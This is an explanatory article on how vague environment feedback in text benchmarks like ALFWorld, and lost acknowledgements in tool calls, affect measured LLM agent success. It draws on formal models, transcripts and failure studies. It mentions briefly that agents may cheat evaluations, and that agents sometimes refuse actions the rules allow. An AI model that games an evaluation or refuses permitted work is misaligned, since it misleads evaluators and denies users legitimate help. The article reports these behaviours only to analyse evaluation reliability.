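# Ambiguous environment feedback and the measured success of LLM agents

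## How text-based agent benchmarks work, and what "Nothing happens" can mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Many of the benchmarks researchers use to compare these agents are simulated worlds made entirely of text. The agent issues a command such as "open fridge 1", and the software returns a sentence or two describing the effect. An agent's score depends on how much these replies reveal, as well as on how well the model plans and reasons, which is what people usually take the score to measure. In ALFWorld, a household simulation from 2020 that is still widely used, a command that breaks one of the simulation's rules produces the reply "Nothing happens." with no explanation. If the agent then fails the task, it may have reasoned badly or it may have lacked information it was never given, but the benchmark records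 the same failure in both cases.

### The loop of action and observation

The *environment* is the simulated world. It holds the true state of every object and determines what each action does. An episode begins with an instruction that states the goal and, in most set-ups, lists the kinds of command available. The agent issues an action, and the environment updates its state and returns a text called the *observation*. The agent then chooses its next action based on what it has read so far. The *interface* between the agent and the environment consists of the instructions, the commands that the environment accepts, and the wording of the observations.

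Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making under uncertainty. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O. A function T: S × A → S gives the next state, and a function Ω: S × A → O gives the text that the agent receives. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only this text, not the state itself. The definition allows Ω to return the same text for different situations, which researchers call state aliasing, so a response such as "Nothing happens." can be ambiguous.

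An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The usual score is the *success rate*, the proportion of trials in which the agent achieves a goal state. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024) define it this way in *Plancraft*, a benchmark built on Minecraft's crafting screen, but consider it too coarse because it ignores how efficiently the agent worked and because environments treat mistakes differently. Some allow any number of wrong actions, while others end the episode at the first. ALFWorld tolerates mistakes, but each one uses up a step.

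### ALFWorld's tasks and rules

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark with a simulated robot and camera images, into text games. In the six types of task, the agent must place an object somewhere, place it after cleaning, heating or cooling it, place two objects of the same kind, or examine an object under a lamp. Most studies report results on 134 "unseen" test games, set in rooms that do not occur in the training games.

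A kitchen may have six cabinets and three drawers, so every object and receptacle has a number, which commands must include. In a short example episode on the benchmark's project page (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*), the agent must examine an alarm clock with the desk lamp. It enters `go to desk 1`, reads a list of what is on the desk, enters `take alarmclock 2 from desk 1`, walks to a side table where the lamp stands, and enters `use desklamp 1`. The environment detects that the goal has been met and ends the game.

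The text environment runs on formal rules written in PDDL, a language that planning researchers use to specify what each action requires (its *preconditions*) and what it changes. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the state records that the player is at the microwave, that a mug is inside it, and that the microwave is closed and can be opened. The command to open the microwave is then *admissible*, meaning that the environment will accept it in that state. The agent doesn't see these records. It can carry only one object at a time, must be in the right place to use a receptacle, and must open a closed cabinet before taking anything out. Unless the instructions include these rules, they are *hidden rules* that the agent has to work out.

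The step limit varies more across studies than the rules do. Shridhar and colleagues stopped an episode after 50 steps, and later studies often use the same limit. But the prompt in *LifeMem* (2026) allows 20 steps, and *State-OPD* (2026), a study of how to train small agents, allows 30.

### One reply, many causes

A successful command in ALFWorld produces a sentence that describes what the agent did, such as "You pick up the cd 1 from the desk 1." Every other command produces "Nothing happens". The paper's appendix lists this reply for both failed actions and actions that change nothing, so it covers at least the following situations.

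| What is wrong | A command that fails | What the agent needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the wrong place | `move pan 1 to countertop 1`, from the stove | Go to the countertop first |
| Its hand is full | `take cd 2 from desk 1`, while holding cd 1 | Put cd 1 somewhere first |
| The receptacle is closed | `take mug 3 from cabinet 6`, with the cabinet shut | Open the cabinet first |
| The object is elsewhere, or has another name | `move mug 3 to coffeemachine 1`, with the mug already inside | Name an object it is holding |
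| The command has the wrong form | `put apple 1 in table 1`, in older releases | Write `in/on` |
| The action makes no sense for that object | `open coffeemachine 1` | Nothing; the machine does not open |

Agents really do most of these things. In one *State-OPD* transcript, the task is to put a clean pan on a countertop, and the agent picks the pan up at a stove burner. Without leaving the stove, it tries to move the pan to each of three countertops, tries the first one twice more, and finally tries to clean the pan at the sink. All six commands get the same reply, and the episode ends. In another transcript, an agent has already put an unwashed mug into a coffee machine and spends its last fourteen turns trying to put it there again.

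Shridhar and colleagues wrote that the observation after a failed action contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same wrong one. Their own agent, a small trained network called BUTLER, got around this with beam search. After a failure, it generated several alternative commands and tried them in order until one worked. Without beam search, BUTLER's success rate in the text games fell from 40% to 19% in familiar rooms and from 37% to 22% in unseen ones. Beam search helped by making BUTLER vary its next attempt, although it gave the agent no new information about what had gone wrong.

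In an example of the wrong-form case, Rozanov and Rei (2024) found in *StateAct* that ALFWorld accepted the placing command only with the literal string "in/on", so `put apple 1 on table 1` failed even though it is better English. They report that the December 2024 release of ALFWorld fixed this by replacing `put` with `move OBJECT to PLACE`. However, prompts written for the old release now give agents a command that the new one lacks, and the failure message does not indicate that the vocabulary has changed. Five of the six task types end with a placement, so on the new release an agent that knew only `put` could finish at most the 18 lamp tasks among the 134 unseen games, or 13%, however well it planned.

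It is hard to tell how often this has spoiled a published result. The *LifeMem* prompt has a capitalised rule that the placing command is ALWAYS `move`, which suggests that its developers had met the problem. Prompts in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) and *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) still list `put` with "in/on", which is a serious error unless the experiments ran on an older release.

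Researchers can also remove much of the ambiguity before the agent acts. The official code, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2021) maintain, can list all admissible commands at each step of the text games. BUTLER did not use these lists; Shridhar and colleagues had found that agents trained with them overfitted and failed to learn preconditions. The prompt in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) includes the list. When the agent is in the middle of a bedroom, the list contains only `go to` commands, `inventory` and `look`, so an agent that keeps to it cannot try to take something out of reach.

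Other prompts state the rules in words. *KnowAgent* (2024) instructs the agent to go to a receptacle before opening it, and *TRAD* (2024) states that the agent can take only one object at a time and that only cabinets, drawers, fridges, safes and microwaves can be opened. Agents in these studies play the same 134 games, but far fewer of the rules are hidden from them.

### Two CDs in a drawer

One episode from *State-OPD* shows how the missing explanation can hurt an agent's performance. The study compares two ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a larger one, Qwen3-32B, as its teacher. In both, the small model plays the games and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each word it writes. The standard method, "vanilla" on-policy distillation, includes the student's earlier reasoning in the teacher's input. The new method removes that reasoning, leaving only the actions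 and observations, and samples extra responses at points where the student is uncertain.

The task is to put two CDs in a drawer. Both agents go to desk 1, which holds cd 1 and cd 2, and take cd 1. Each then enters `take cd 2 from desk 1` and gets "Nothing happens." Up to this point, their actions and observations are identical.

In its written reasoning, the agent trained with the new method first considers whether the desk might not count as a receptacle. It then drops that idea and suggests that it can perhaps carry only one item at a time. It moves cd 1 to drawer 1, takes cd 2, moves that to the drawer too, and finishes in six turns.

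The vanilla agent notes that it is holding only cd 1 and concludes that taking cd 2 "should be possible". It considers that its first attempt may have contained a typo, checks the command, finds it correct, and enters it again. It repeats the command until the episode ends at turn 30, for a total of 28 identical commands and 28 identical replies. Over four runs of this task, the first agent succeeded three times and the vanilla agent never did.

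The paper offers this case as an illustration, based on only four runs, but the pattern holds across ALFWorld. Both agents repeated a failed command once at similar rates, about 8% of the time. The vanilla agent went on to eight or more fruitless repeats after 4.29% of its failures, compared with 0.07% for the other agent. Tasks with two objects also seem to be hard for small models in general. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) left them out of its ALFWorld experiments because success stayed below 10% after the first stage of training.

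In the successful run, the agent put both CDs in the drawer without going to the drawer or opening it, whereas the agent with the pan could not reach a countertop from the stove. The most likely explanation is that the desk and the drawer occupy the same spot in the simulation and that the drawer was already open, but the transcript doesn't confirm this. An agent trying to learn the rules from the successful run might reasonably conclude that it can place things at a distance, and it would then get "Nothing happens" when it tried this in the next kitchen.

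### How other environments answer an invalid action

The way researchers run an agent can leave it with even less feedback than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens." In *PACE*, the agent commits to as many as eight commands before it sees another observation. An invalid command in the middle does not stop the rest, and the agent gets no message when it occurs.

ScienceWorld, a text environment with tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum, gives a longer reply, but it can still suggest the wrong cause. In another *State-OPD* episode, an agent in a bathroom enters `go to hallway` and gets "No known action matches that input." The command has the right form, but the bathroom's only door leads to the kitchen, so the agent must go back that way. The reply suggests a wording problem, so the vanilla agent considered whether the command needed the word "the" and kept trying the same impossible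 move until it reached the limit. The other agent recalled from the opening description that the hallway adjoined the kitchen, went back, and finished in ten turns.

In *Plancraft*, error messages identify what was wrong with the agent's action. An agent that tries to move an item from a slot to the same slot is told that the two slots must differ, and one that asks for too large a quantity is told that the quantity is out of range. Interfaces to ALFWorld can also identify some errors. In *Cortex* (2026), the software around the agent checks whether the model's output contains an action. If it doesn't, the software returns a message that no action was found and that the agent should supply one in the proper tag. By contrast, in the coffee-machine transcript from *State-OPD*, the response to an empty action was "Nothing happens."

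The vanilla agent had the information that it was holding cd 1, but it lacked the rule that made this fact matter, and nothing it had read contained that rule. The agent trained with the new method had the same underlying model, the same instructions and the same two-word reply, yet it guessed the rule on its next turn. Both agents had also been told that "Nothing happens." meant an invalid action or a wrong command format, and that they should try a different valid action, but the vanilla agent did not try one.

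If the agent would have finished the task once told that it could carry only one object, its failure was a *rule-learning failure*, meaning that it could do the task but could not infer the rule from the feedback. If it would have failed even after being told the rule, the failure was one of capability. The success rate for this task is zero out of four in both cases, but researchers can distinguish them by supplying the rule or by changing only the wording of the message.

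## When a message leaves the agent unable to know what to do

After reading "Nothing happens.", an agent has to choose its next action without knowing why the last one failed. In some environments, it can find the reason by taking a few more steps. In others, it never receives the information it needs, so no amount of reasoning will reliably lead it to the right action. The theory of decisions under uncertainty distinguishes these two situations, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a vague message hinders an agent that can recover.

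### What an agent can learn from a message

In a partially observable decision process the agent cannot see the state, so the best it can do is keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After taking action a and reading text o, it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would have produced o, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

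b′(s) ∝ P(o | s, a) · b(s)

A successful action also changes the state, which takes a further calculation, but a rejected command in ALFWorld leaves everything where it was.

Suppose an agent tries to take a mug from a cabinet and thinks five situations are equally likely: the command will work, the agent is in the wrong place, its hand is full, the cabinet is closed, or the mug is elsewhere. Each has a probability of 1/5. The reply "Nothing happens." is impossible if the command works and certain in the other four situations, so the probability of each of those four rises to 1/4. The agent has learned that something is wrong, but the four causes are still equally likely. If the reply had said that the cabinet was closed, the probability of that cause would have risen to 1.

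An agent with a good memory can often do better than this, since it has a record of where it went and what it picked up. But it also needs the rules to interpret that record, and the agent that tried 28 times to take a second CD lacked the relevant one. The same formula covers this case if we count the unknown rule as part of the hidden state. The reply "Nothing happens." is equally probable whether the agent can carry only one object or the desk does not count as a receptacle, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

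### The interface as a set of functions

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation*, give a formal account of where this information goes missing. Their paper presents ALIGN, a system that writes clearer interfaces automatically. They start from an environment that returns raw feedback to each action and comes with a fixed description of itself, I. Between this environment and the agent sits an interface made of three functions:

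- f_info: I → Ĩ turns the description into the instructions that the agent reads at the start.
- f_act: A_agent → A_env ∪ {⊥} turns the agent's output into a command, or into the symbol ⊥ if it contains no readable command.
- f_obs: S × A_env × O_raw → O_agent turns the raw feedback into the text that the agent reads.

The interface can name the cause of a failure because f_obs takes as inputs the action the agent attempted and the state at that moment, as well as the raw feedback. A function that received only the words "Nothing happens." would have to return the same text every time, whatever the cause.

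Liu and colleagues identify two faults. *State aliasing* occurs when f_obs maps different error states to the same observation. For example, an agent in the wrong location and an agent reaching for a missing object both receive the message "Nothing happens." *Under-specified constraints* occur when f_info omits important preconditions from the instructions, such as the rule that an agent must go to a receptacle before opening it.

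In ALFWorld the two faults make each other worse. The agent with the CDs could have explained the bare reply from its own record if the instructions had included the one-object limit, and it could have learned the limit from a reply that mentioned the object it was already holding. An agent that knows every rule and remembers what it has seen can explain most of ALFWorld's failures by itself, so aliasing mainly harms agents that lack the rules.

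A more informative message could also reveal part of the solution. Liu and colleagues set the limit at what they call a mechanic-level message, which must depend only on the current state and the attempted action. It must not mention the task's goal, point to the target or spell out a procedure. For example, "You are already holding cd 1" would be allowed, but "The mug you need is in cabinet 4" would not.

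### When better reasoning cannot settle the choice

State aliasing is harmless if the same next action is right in every state that the agent might be in. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, a study of agents that use external software tools, defines a narrower and more serious condition. Let h be the full history of what has happened, Γ(h) what the agent can see of it through the interface, and A_safe(h) the set of next actions that meet the requirements of the task and of safety. Two histories h and h′ create *operational ambiguity* when

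Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A_safe(h) ∩ A_safe(h′) = ∅.

In words, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, and no action is acceptable in both.

Wang's example is a request that times out after it may already have taken effect. Suppose the request is a payment. The agent gets the same timeout whether or not the payment went through. If it went through and the network lost the confirmation, the agent should stop, because a retry could charge the customer twice. If the payment never happened, the agent should retry, because stopping would leave the bill unpaid.

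Let p be the probability that the agent retries after reading it. Because the agent has the same information in both histories, p is the same in both. The agent is therefore right with probability p if the payment failed and 1 − p if it went through. These add up to 1, so no policy can be certain of acting correctly in both cases. If q is the share of timeouts in which the payment went through, the agent's overall rate of correct choices is

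q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p,

which can never exceed the larger of q and 1 − q. A stronger model may estimate q better and bet on the likelier case. But if 70% of timeouts follow a completed payment, the best available policy is never to retry, and it is wrong 30% of the time.

This result depends on which actions the agent can take. If the payment service lets it look up a payment's status, doing so is safe in both histories, and the ambiguity in Wang's sense disappears. The same is true if the agent can ask a person who knows.

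However, a look-up doesn't always show the agent whether it should retry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and told them to carry out every action exactly once. When a request had taken effect and only the acknowledgement was lost, the six frontier models usually looked up the result before doing anything else, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still in transit, the same look-up found nothing, and these models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

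Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this second problem. He compares a world in which the request never executes with one in which it executes after a delay δ. Any policy guaranteed to complete the task within some time T in the first world must resend the request by then. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the lag before a completed action shows up in a look-up, every look-up in that period returns the same result in both worlds. The policy therefore resends the request in the second world too, and the original later executes as a duplicate.

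If the agent knows the maximum delay, it can resolve the uncertainty by waiting. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved it in only 84%.

Li also had the network deliver some requests twice. The agent then reads an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to suspect a problem. Eight of the nine models, from GPT-5.4 mini to the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, produced duplicates in 74% or 75% of these episodes. We would expect this if the agents were limited by missing information rather than by the quality of their reasoning. The choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when a look-up could resolve the fault, but 8% when it could not. For the faults a look-up could not resolve,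 the services' own rules for repeating and looking up requests accounted for 81%.

### Why an agent can recover in ALFWorld

ALFWorld's failure message does not normally create operational ambiguity. A rejected command changes nothing, so a wrong guess does no damage and the agent can try something else. It can also investigate with commands such as `inventory`, `look` and `examine`, which the prompt in *AutoContext* (2025) lists as available. These are safe whatever caused the failure, so the possible causes have some safe actions in common.

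*TextualRL* (2026), which optimises an agent's written instructions, produced the rule that if a take or move command returns "Nothing happens," the agent should immediately use `inventory` to confirm what it is carrying. This check takes one step and could help an agent like one in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) that was carrying a hand towel and could not tell whether its hand was full or the object could not be picked up.

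Checking the inventory, though, only tells the agent what it is carrying, not how much it is allowed to carry. The agent with the CDs would have read that it was carrying cd 1, which it already knew. To discover the one-object limit, it needed to experiment, for example by putting the CD down and trying again.

Repeating the same command is also an experiment, and in some environments it is the right one. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) altered ALFWorld so that 30% of otherwise valid manipulations failed at random. They ran a simple script that searches receptacles in a fixed order and then follows a template for the type of task. Its success rate on the unseen games fell from 100% to 33.6%. When they added an instruction to repeat any action that returned "Nothing happens.", the success rate returned to 100%, with fewer than two extra steps.

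Ordinary ALFWorld has no random failures, so immediately repeating a failed action never helps. An agent that doesn't know this might reasonably retry once or twice, but uncertainty about the environment cannot justify 28 identical attempts. Even if 30% of valid actions failed at random, the probability of a valid action failing three times in a row would be only 2.7% (0.3³).

Recovery also depends on having steps left. An agent with two plausible explanations and time for only one more command is in much the same position as the agent with the payment, because a wrong guess loses the game. Earlier in the game, the same ambiguity might only have used up extra steps.

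### What a vague message costs in steps

If the agent can test each of the four equally likely causes with a single command, and tries them in any order without repeating one, it needs an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 tries to find the right one. With a message that identifies the cause, it needs one. Six such failures in an episode therefore take an average of 15 steps instead of 6, out of a typical limit of 50, if the agent learns nothing from one failure to the next.

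The agent needs considerably fewer steps if it learns from the first failure. If all six failures have the same cause and the agent remembers the remedy after the first, it spends 2.5 steps on that one and 1 on each of the other five, for a total of 7.5. If it also stops breaking the rule, the later failures never occur, and the total is 2.5 steps, compared with 1 when the message is specific.

The agent may have to learn all four rules, one after another. Each rule it learns and then obeys leaves one fewer explanation for the next failure, so the four rules take an average of 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 steps to learn. That makes 7 steps, compared with 4 if the messages are specific. For an agent that learns well, the vague message adds only a few steps at the start of the episode.

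Bad search has the opposite effect. An agent that forgets what it has tried and picks one of the four remedies at random each time needs four tries on average.

| What the agent does | Average steps spent on six failures |
|---|---|
| Reads a specific message each time | 6 |
| Learns the remedy from the first failure (all six have the same cause) | 7.5 |
| Tries each remedy once, but learns nothing between failures | 15 |
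| Picks a remedy at random on every try | 24 |
| Repeats the command that failed | No limit; it never recovers |

These figures are probably too low for ALFWorld, where a test often takes two commands, one to remove the suspected obstacle and another to repeat the original action. Two commands per test would double the 15 to 30 and the 6 to 12. The four causes are also rarely equally likely, and an agent that tests the most likely one first will do better than the average.

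Liu and colleagues compared step counts on ALFWorld tasks that the same basic agent solved with both interfaces. The agent took an average of 34.0 steps with the original messages and 17.7 with ALIGN's interface. The difference of about 16 steps is larger than the 9 in the simple calculation, and it excludes tasks that the agent failed with the original messages.

### Two ways to repair an interface

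Wang describes two kinds of repair. One is to *distinguish the states*, so that the agent sees something different in each history and Γ(h) no longer equals Γ(h′). Naming the violated precondition in the reply does this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes another way to do it, a software wrapper that checks whether an action has already taken effect before allowing a retry.

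Alternatively, the designer can *stabilise the continuation*, which means making one action safe in all the possible states. The agent can then proceed without knowing what happened. The standard way to do this is with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives another request with the same key, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action.

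*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes a case in which a request times out and a look-up finds no record of it. Three situations fit this evidence, and the table shows how many times the action ends up taking effect in each.

| The agent's next action | The original failed for good | The original is still running | The original finished but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
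| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, without resolving the matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and treat the task as complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key gives the right result in every column. RetryBench also scores whether the agent's evidence justified a retry, regardless of the outcome. Without a valid key, a retry is justified only if the evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without taking effect. An agent that retries with a different key and happens to be in the first column gets the right result by luck, but a benchmark that checked only the final state would give it full credit.

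A safe action helps only if the agent chooses it. When the prompt also displayed an invalid key, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made the safe retry in 39 of 40 decisions if that key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 if it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". The agents in Li's sandbox used keys more reliably. When every service accepted keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in transit and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request produced a duplicate.

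Both repairs are possible in ALFWorld too. The interface could distinguish the states by rewriting the observation, or it could stabilise the continuation by automatically walking the agent to a cabinet whenever it tries to open one, so that the command works from anywhere in the room. PhD students who built an interface by hand for the ALIGN study did something similar by having it issue `go to` before each action. Rewriting the message gives the agent better information about the same task, but automatic walking removes part of the task, so an experimenter can no longer attribute a higher score to the wording alone.

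### What follows for success rates, and what does not

The step calculation suggests that vague messages should lower success rates more when the step limit is tight. Suppose the direct route through a task takes 10 steps, and the agent runs into six failures on the way. With specific messages it finishes in about 16 steps, and with vague ones in about 25. Under a limit of 30 or 50 steps, the agent succeeds either way, but under a limit of 20, it fails if the messages are vague.

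The effect should also be larger for agents that do not know the rules. An agent that learned the rules in training or read them in its prompt breaks them less often, and when it does break one, it can usually work out what went wrong. A general-purpose model with a short prompt has neither advantage, and if it keeps no memory between games, it has to relearn the same rules from its mistakes in each game.

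The theory cannot predict the size of the effect, which depends on how often agents break rules, how many explanations they consider, and whether they vary their attempts. Researchers have to measure all three. Wang's experiments don't supply these frequencies because they trigger each fault deliberately. They measure how much a repair helps once something has gone wrong.

The script that Chen and Chen ran on the unmodified benchmark solved the unseen games in 9.7 steps on average, which leaves about 40 to spare under the usual limit of 50. An agent that knew an equally good route and searched sensibly after each failure could waste a dozen steps and still finish nearly every game. If rewriting the messages raises success rates sharply at that limit, the main reason cannot be that it saves agents the extra steps of an orderly search. More likely, the agents were stuck in loops and the new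 wording got them out. But an agent that ignores the messages would gain nothing from better ones.

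## What transcripts show about agents that receive uninformative messages

Researchers can check whether agents get stuck after vague messages by reading transcripts of failed runs. This evidence is observational because the researchers don't change anything about the runs. A transcript contains every command and reply, and often the agent's written reasoning, which can show what the agent believed had gone wrong.

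### A hand towel instead of a cloth

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* presents a game-playing agent that can return a simulated room to an earlier saved state while keeping written lessons from the attempt it abandoned. The same language model also acts as a reviewer that decides when to go back and diagnoses what went wrong. In one ALFWorld episode, run with DeepSeek-V3, the task is to put a clean cloth on a countertop.

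The agent needs a cloth but starts by taking a hand towel. When it tries to clean the towel at the sink, the reply is "Nothing happens." It gets the same reply when it tries to take a bar of soap. It finds cloth 3 on the countertop, but `take cloth 3 from countertop 1` also produces "Nothing happens." because the agent is still holding the towel. Six more commands should have finished the task: put down the towel, take the cloth, go to the sink, clean the cloth, return to the countertop, and put the cloth there.

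The identical replies probably had two causes. The agent couldn't take the soap or the cloth because its hand was full. That doesn't explain the failed cleaning, since an agent has to hold an object to clean it. The cleaning presumably failed because ALFWorld does not count hand towels as washable. The reviewer concluded instead that the sink could not clean things and that the soap was perhaps "not interactable", although agents in the same experiment had cleaned objects at a sink 80 times.

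The first two rollbacks took the agent back to a point where it was already holding the towel. The software's stated reason for the second rollback was that keeping the towel would allow other ways of cleaning it. As more attempts to take things failed, the memory filled with entries about objects that supposedly could not be used, including four that named cloth 3.

The fourth rollback returned the agent to the start of the game, when its hand was empty. It could have gone straight to the countertop and taken the cloth, but it picked up the towel again and tried to clean it. It then repeatedly walked to the sink, failed to clean the towel, and rolled back, even while writing that this had failed in earlier attempts. When the episode ended after 100 steps, the agent had tried to clean the towel eight times and to take the cloth five times.

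A wrong lesson does not always do this much damage. In a ScienceWorld episode from the same paper, an agent in a bedroom tries to pick up a battery it left in the workshop. The environment replies "No known action matches that input." The lesson saved to memory is that moving an object requires the correct syntax. A rollback then happens to return the agent to the workshop, where the same command works. The agent finishes the task without identifying the problem.

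The towel episode is an extreme case. The paper's failure examples were selected from runs with repeated rollbacks, and these runs had a higher step limit than the main experiments. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 94% of ALFWorld games with this method and 86% with a standard agent.

### How often agents loop

Researchers can count failed commands automatically across thousands of transcripts. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) finds invalid actions in ALFWorld by searching for the text "nothing happens", and the ALIGN study measures how often agents repeat invalid actions. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) released 47,022 transcripts from text games and a detector that flags agents for repeating exactly the same command after it has failed. The detector ignores rewordings by design, so it misses an agent that phrases the same impossible action five different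 ways.

An agent can also fail without getting into such a loop. In tests of *SkillFM* (2026), a system that gives agents written advice on how to do tasks, the agent failed 46 of 274 ALFWorld games, but only 21 of those runs contained an inadmissible action.

The other 25 failed runs in *SkillFM* contained no rejected commands, so ambiguous replies to rejected commands cannot explain them. The main problem was finding the right object. In 29 of the 46 runs the agent never picked anything up, and in 10 it took only objects of the wrong kind. One agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop, but it found, cleaned and placed a butter knife instead. All of its commands worked, so a better failure message would not have helped.

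Strong models now do well even with ALFWorld's original messages. Eight of the ten highest-scoring models in *TALES* completed all 12 of its ALFWorld games with a minimal prompt and a limit of 100 steps. The paper lists ALFWorld as the only one of its five game collections that gives no specific details when an action fails.

How often agents loop does not show why they loop. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs by a small web-browsing agent and found that 71 consisted of unproductive repetition, such as repeatedly clicking the same thing. The paper takes this as a sign of "a missing feedback signal rather than a missing skill", but a model that responds badly to adequate feedback would also repeat itself. In the episode with the two CDs, one agent looped and another escaped after identical replies. Similarly, in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained to imitate examples repeated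 one failed placement for more than 30 steps, while a model that had also learned to judge actions recovered from the same reply.

### Failures caused by the environment

An agent can also be misled by a reply to a command that worked. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, collected 142 failed runs, containing 3,656 turns, by three OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The tasks involved airline and retail customer service, a file system, a customer-relations database (CRM) and medical records. For each run, the researchers found the first part of the task that the agent got wrong and assigned it to one of six failure modes. They then changed the environments to prevent these failures and ran the agents again. The table gives their counts for GPT-4.1 on the 150 tasks they used for the analysis. (Some percentages in the paper's text differ slightly from these counts.)

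| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Before the changes | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space navigation | The agent does not find all the information it needs | 13 (25%) | 2 |
| State awareness | It loses track of where it is, such as which folder it is in | 3 (6%) | 1 |
| Tool output processing | It has the information but makes an error, such as miscalculating an average | 14 (26%) | 6 |
| Domain rule violation | It breaks a rule, or refuses something the rules allow | 4 (8%) | 4 |
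| User instruction following | It does not do what the user asked | 7 (13%) | 11 |
| Resource exhaustion | It runs out of turns or tokens | 12 (23%) | 8 |
| Total | | 53 | 32 |

Song and colleagues call the first two modes exploration failures and the next three exploitation failures. Exploration failures made up 30% of the total for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3.

The medical benchmark has the clearest example of an uninformative message. By default, its search tool returned only part of a patient's records, and agents often did not realise there were more. These navigation failures accounted for 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on these tasks. When Song and colleagues changed the tool to state how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved, all ten disappeared. But agents now read so many records that four runs exceeded the token limit, and another broke a rule.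 The total fell from 11 failures to 5, a smaller improvement than one would expect from the labels.

Across the three models, the changes raised success rates by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside. The 7.0-point gain is the better guide to what such changes would achieve elsewhere.

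Clearer messages account for only part of these gains. Some of the changes did work that the agent would otherwise have had to do, such as sorting products by price, checking whether a booking could be changed, or running the likely next command in advance. Song and colleagues show that the environment affects the score, but their averages do not separate the effect of clearer messages from the effect of this extra help.

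### Scores that understate ability

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely study transcripts along with the agent's instructions and the grader's decisions. A pass-or-fail result can overstate an agent's ability if the agent cheated, or understate it if something outside its control got in the way.

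One group of obstacles to agents' success has been called environmental barriers. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks. Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Epoch AI found that changing the software around the model raised results on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in code, by up to 20%. Grading errors can also distort results. A scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark from the evaluator METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

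In their own analysis of τ-Bench Airline, where agents handle requests from simulated customers, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. When they excluded these 25 tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from an average of 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

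Part of this increase comes from how they searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether the tasks are faulty or just very hard. The correction therefore depends on their inspection of each task. A separate review by researchers at Amazon supports it, since it flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

These faults also affect *Aegis*, which took its airline tasks from the same benchmark. If the expected answer contradicts the policy, an agent that follows the policy will fail, and the researchers may blame the agent.

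ALFWorld's ambiguous messages are a milder problem than a faulty task because they don't make success impossible. A simple script can complete all of the unseen games. The messages cause a score to understate ability only if some agents that failed could have finished with a better explanation, which a failed transcript cannot confirm.

### How far people and models agree on causes

Careful reviewers disagree about whether a task is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues and Amazon both reviewed the 50 airline tasks and agreed on 41. Language models given the transcripts and a detailed rubric did somewhat worse. GPT-5 matched the judgments of Kirgis and colleagues on 36 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40, while a coin toss would have matched about 25. Both models caught nearly all the faulty tasks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 that the human reviewers considered sound, and Sonnet flagged nine. Relying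 on either model alone would therefore have overstated the number of faulty tasks.

Agreement is also limited when readers must find the exact step that caused a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers independently labelled failures in multi-agent systems. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step caused the failure. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models labelled the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 (51%), and people had to settle 384.

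Readers seem to do better at naming the type of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) measures agreement between a person and a model with Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, and reports 0.72 for failures described in the literature and 0.81 for failures from GitHub.

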